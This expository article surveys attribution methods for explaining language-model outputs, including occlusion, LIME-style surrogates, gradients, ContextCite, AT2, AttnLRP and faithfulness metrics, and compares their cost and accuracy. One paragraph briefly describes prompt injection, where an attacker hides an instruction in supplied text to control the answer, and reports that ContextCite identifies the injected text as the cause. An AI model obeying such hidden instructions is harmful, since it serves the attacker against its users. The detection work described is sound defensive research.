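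It is also hard to measure how much a part of the prompt matters when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Suppose a prompt contains the numbers 3 and 4, and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12" before answering "12". If we delete the 3 from the prompt but keep the written step, the answer stays likely and the 3 seems unimportant. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) therefore traces credit back through the generated text to the prompt. This improved all five explainers it was combined with, in all 40 comparisons across two models, two datasets and two deletion metrics.

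### The cost of a 1,000-token prompt

Suppose an answer has ten sentences and each needs its own explanation. One forward pass over the prompt and the finished answer gives the probability of every answer token, so an explainer that alters the prompt can reuse its queries for all ten sentences. A gradient method needs a separate backward pass for each sentence, because a backward pass starts from a single number.

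| Explainer | One answer sentence | Ten answer sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, token by token | 1,001 forward | 1,001 forward |
| Occlusion, sentence by sentence | 41 forward | 41 forward |
| Surrogate with 256 samples | 256 forward | 256 forward |
| Surrogate with 32 samples | 32 forward | 32 forward |
| Plain gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 10 backward |
| Integrated Gradients, 16 steps | 16 forward, 16 backward | 16 forward, 160 backward |

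The plain gradient is by far the fastest to compute for one sentence, but it can lose that advantage over a small surrogate when there are ten. Timings in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) imply that a backward pass through an eight-billion-parameter model took up to four times as long as a forward pass. At that rate, ten gradients take as long as 41 forward passes, which is longer than the 32-sample surrogate takes.

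The surrogate can estimate 40 sentence weights from 32 samples only if most of the weights are close to zero. More elaborate gradient methods do not always need less computation than surrogate methods. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) places a version of Integrated Gradients between LIME and SHAP in the computation it needs.

Occlusion also has shortcuts, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists three: reusing stored calculations, searching large blocks of text before small ones, and querying a model that needs less compute. The paper itself studies how many model calls are enough to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once.

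### Models without access to gradients

Many language models are available only through an interface that accepts and returns text, so outsiders can't run a backward pass on them. Outsiders also can't estimate gradients by making small changes to the input, as they could with tables of numbers, because the interface accepts whole tokens and not slightly altered embeddings.

Surrogates and occlusion still work if the interface reports the probability of a given answer. If it returns only text, the user has to estimate that probability by running each altered prompt many times and counting how often the answer appears. For a probability near 0.5, 100 runs give a standard error of 0.05, so a surrogate with 32 altered prompts would need 3,200 runs. The user could instead compute gradients on an open model, but these would explain that model, not the one behind the interface.

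### ContextCite and its successor

ContextCite is a surrogate explainer for language models. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, designed it to find which sentences of a supplied text led to a statement in the answer. It works much like LIME:

1. Keep or delete each sentence of the text at random, with equal chances, and repeat this 32 times or more.
2. Compute the probability p of the original statement for each shortened text, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
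3. Fit a linear model with the Lasso, which sets weak weights to zero, and report the weights as the attribution.

In one example, 32 queries were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Only two sentences mattered much, and the effect of removing both was nearly the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The Lasso suits such cases but would do worse on a summary that drew a little from every paragraph.

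The researchers compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, attention weights, text similarity and a gradient method on two models and three datasets. They measured how far the answer's log-probability fell after removing the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. They also removed random sets of sentences and correlated the answer's actual probability with the sum of the remaining sentences' scores. With 32 samples, ContextCite matched or beat every other method on both metrics.

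The comparison put the gradient method at a disadvantage in two ways. The second metric removes sentences at random, as ContextCite does to create its training samples, so a surrogate with enough samples is bound to do well. The gradient method added up the absolute slopes of all the tokens in a sentence, so its score can't be negative, and a 40-token sentence gets eight times the score of a 5-token sentence with equally large slopes. *TracLLM* (2025) aggregated gradients in the same way when it found them too noisy for tracing answers to long texts. These results are evidence against summed absolute gradients, but they don't test signed or propagation methods.

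Better evidence for ContextCite comes from prompt injection, where an attacker hides an instruction in the text to control the answer. When an attack succeeds, the injected text is known to be the cause, and ContextCite ranked it first more than 95% of the time. This test doesn't depend on how the answer's probability falls when text is removed.

Its successor, AT2, avoids fitting a new surrogate for every answer. A language model has many attention heads, each of which weights earlier tokens differently when the model writes the next one. AT2 adds up the weights that the heads give to a sentence:

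aᵢ = Σ θₕ × (attention of head h to sentence i).

AT2 learns the coefficients θₕ once, from 32 removals on each of 2,000 examples. This takes about 64,000 forward passes, the same number needed for 2,000 ContextCite explanations. Afterwards, each explanation takes less than half the time of one forward pass. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that AT2 consistently beat summed absolute gradients and performed about as well as surrogates fitted to each example. Unlike ContextCite, which works from the model's outputs alone, AT2 needs the model's attention weights.

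Removing whole sentences also weakens the objection that removal produces unfamiliar inputs, because an article with a sentence missing is still ordinary text, unlike a sentence full of gaps. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises this objection. It argues that scores are faithful only if they predict the effect of a change and the model has seen that kind of change in training. It concludes that gradients fail the first condition because they describe only tiny changes, and that removal fails the second.

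### AttnLRP

AttnLRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers. As *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes it, an efficient version multiplies the input by a modified gradient:

aᵢ = xᵢ × (modified slope of the score with respect to xᵢ).

LRP needs only one backward pass, with modified rules for attention, normalisation and other non-linear steps. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so ordinary gradient times input can count the same product twice, as it did in the interaction example. LRP aims to preserve the total attribution instead.

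*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tested this approach on models that read lists of genes, by masking the genes with the highest attribution scores. AttnLRP's rules scored better than Integrated Gradients in all three settings (1.28 vs. 1.16, 0.95 vs. 0.07 and 5.14 vs. −1.58, where higher is better). This comparison included no surrogate and ContextCite's included no propagation method, so neither shows which type of method would score higher on the same model.

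AttnLRP's rules have to fit the model's layers. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes DynamicLRP, a general method that follows the record of operations standard software keeps for computing gradients.

### A metric that favoured keeping more words

Some recent metrics for language models mask words at random instead of removing a fixed number. Each word's attribution, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, becomes its probability of being kept. If D is the distance between the model's next-token probabilities for the full and the masked prompt, and D₀ is the same distance when every word is masked, then

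soft sufficiency = (D₀ − D)/D₀, or zero if this is negative.

Soft comprehensiveness keeps each word with one minus that probability and divides the new distance by D₀. Higher is better for both.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that an explainer with higher average scores keeps more words, which helps its sufficiency whether or not it ranks the words well. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and scored 0.132 on sufficiency, second only to Huang and Chan's own method. Integrated Gradients kept 18 words and scored 0.089. Value Zeroing, a removal-based method that switches off each token's internal representation, kept 8 words and came last with 0.032.

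Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that all explainers keep the same expected share of words. Suppose one explainer gives four words the scores (0.64, 0.16, 0.16, 0.04) and another gives them (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Both rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps 1 word on average and the second keeps 1.8. Squaring the second list produces the first, so the two explainers get the same result after correction. Huang and Chan repeat this for shares from 5% to 95% and report the area under the curve.

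With the correction, random scores fall to last place on film reviews for both models tested, Llama and Mistral, and Value Zeroing rises to first for one model and second for the other. Over all five datasets, no explainer dominates on sufficiency, but only gradient times input is in the top three for both models.

The corrected comprehensiveness is less convincing. Random scores average 0.779 on one model, higher than Value Zeroing and attention, and 0.499 on the other, higher than gradient times input and the plain gradient. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, has the best average on both models, but they used these same metrics to choose how many layers it uses for each dataset and model. On one model, its lead also depends on a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where scores are several times larger than elsewhere. Without that dataset,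 Value Zeroing has the highest average.

They also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests on three classification datasets. Deletion measures how often the prediction flips as the top words disappear, and insertion measures how often it still differs as they return:

| Explainer | Llama, deletion (higher is better) | Llama, insertion (lower is better) | Mistral, deletion | Mistral, insertion | Seconds per explanation, Llama |
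|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.150 | 0.283 | 0.162 | 45.20 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.266 | 0.142 | 0.261 | 0.142 | 0.95 |
| Gradient times input | 0.265 | 0.144 | 0.260 | 0.143 | 0.63 |
| Plain gradient | 0.246 | 0.152 | 0.259 | 0.140 | 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.245 | 0.153 | 0.252 | 0.152 | 6.45 |
| Random order | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.238 | 0.224 | – |

Value Zeroing beats every gradient method in the table on deletion but loses to DeepLIFT and gradient times input on insertion. Value Zeroing takes about 70 times as long as gradient times input, so the gradient methods are much more efficient here, even on deletion, where they score worse. The study didn't include LIME or KernelSHAP. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) tested LIME and occlusion alongside gradient methods on six language models, but with only seven prompts.

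*ICE* (2026) compared gradients with attention on seven models in six languages and found that the results depended on how the test altered the text. In French, the gradient led attention 73.4% to 59.6% on one model, while in German, attention was slightly ahead on another.

### SHAP and Integrated Gradients on internal features

Researchers also use attributions to study what happens inside a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of them zero for any one text. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained small classifiers to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from such features in GPT-2, an early language model. They explained these classifiers with SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Then they increased each feature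 inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's output shifted between "wonderful" and "awful".

SHAP and Integrated Gradients give identical scores for a linear classifier when both use the average input as the baseline. For a small neural network with 116 features, the correlation between the size of the attributions and the size of the measured effects was 0.279 for SHAP and 0.278 for Integrated Gradients. The explainers were about equally accurate but ranked the features differently, with a correlation of only 0.617 between their rankings. Neither predicted the direction of the effects.

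Xie and Al-Moubayed computed SHAP with a version that uses a modified backward pass and fits no surrogate to sampled inputs, so the near-tie isn't between a surrogate and a gradient method. The low correlations are also hard to interpret, because the attributions explain the small classifier while the measured effects are GPT-2's. A feature can help the classifier recognise sentiment even if GPT-2 hardly uses it to predict the next word.
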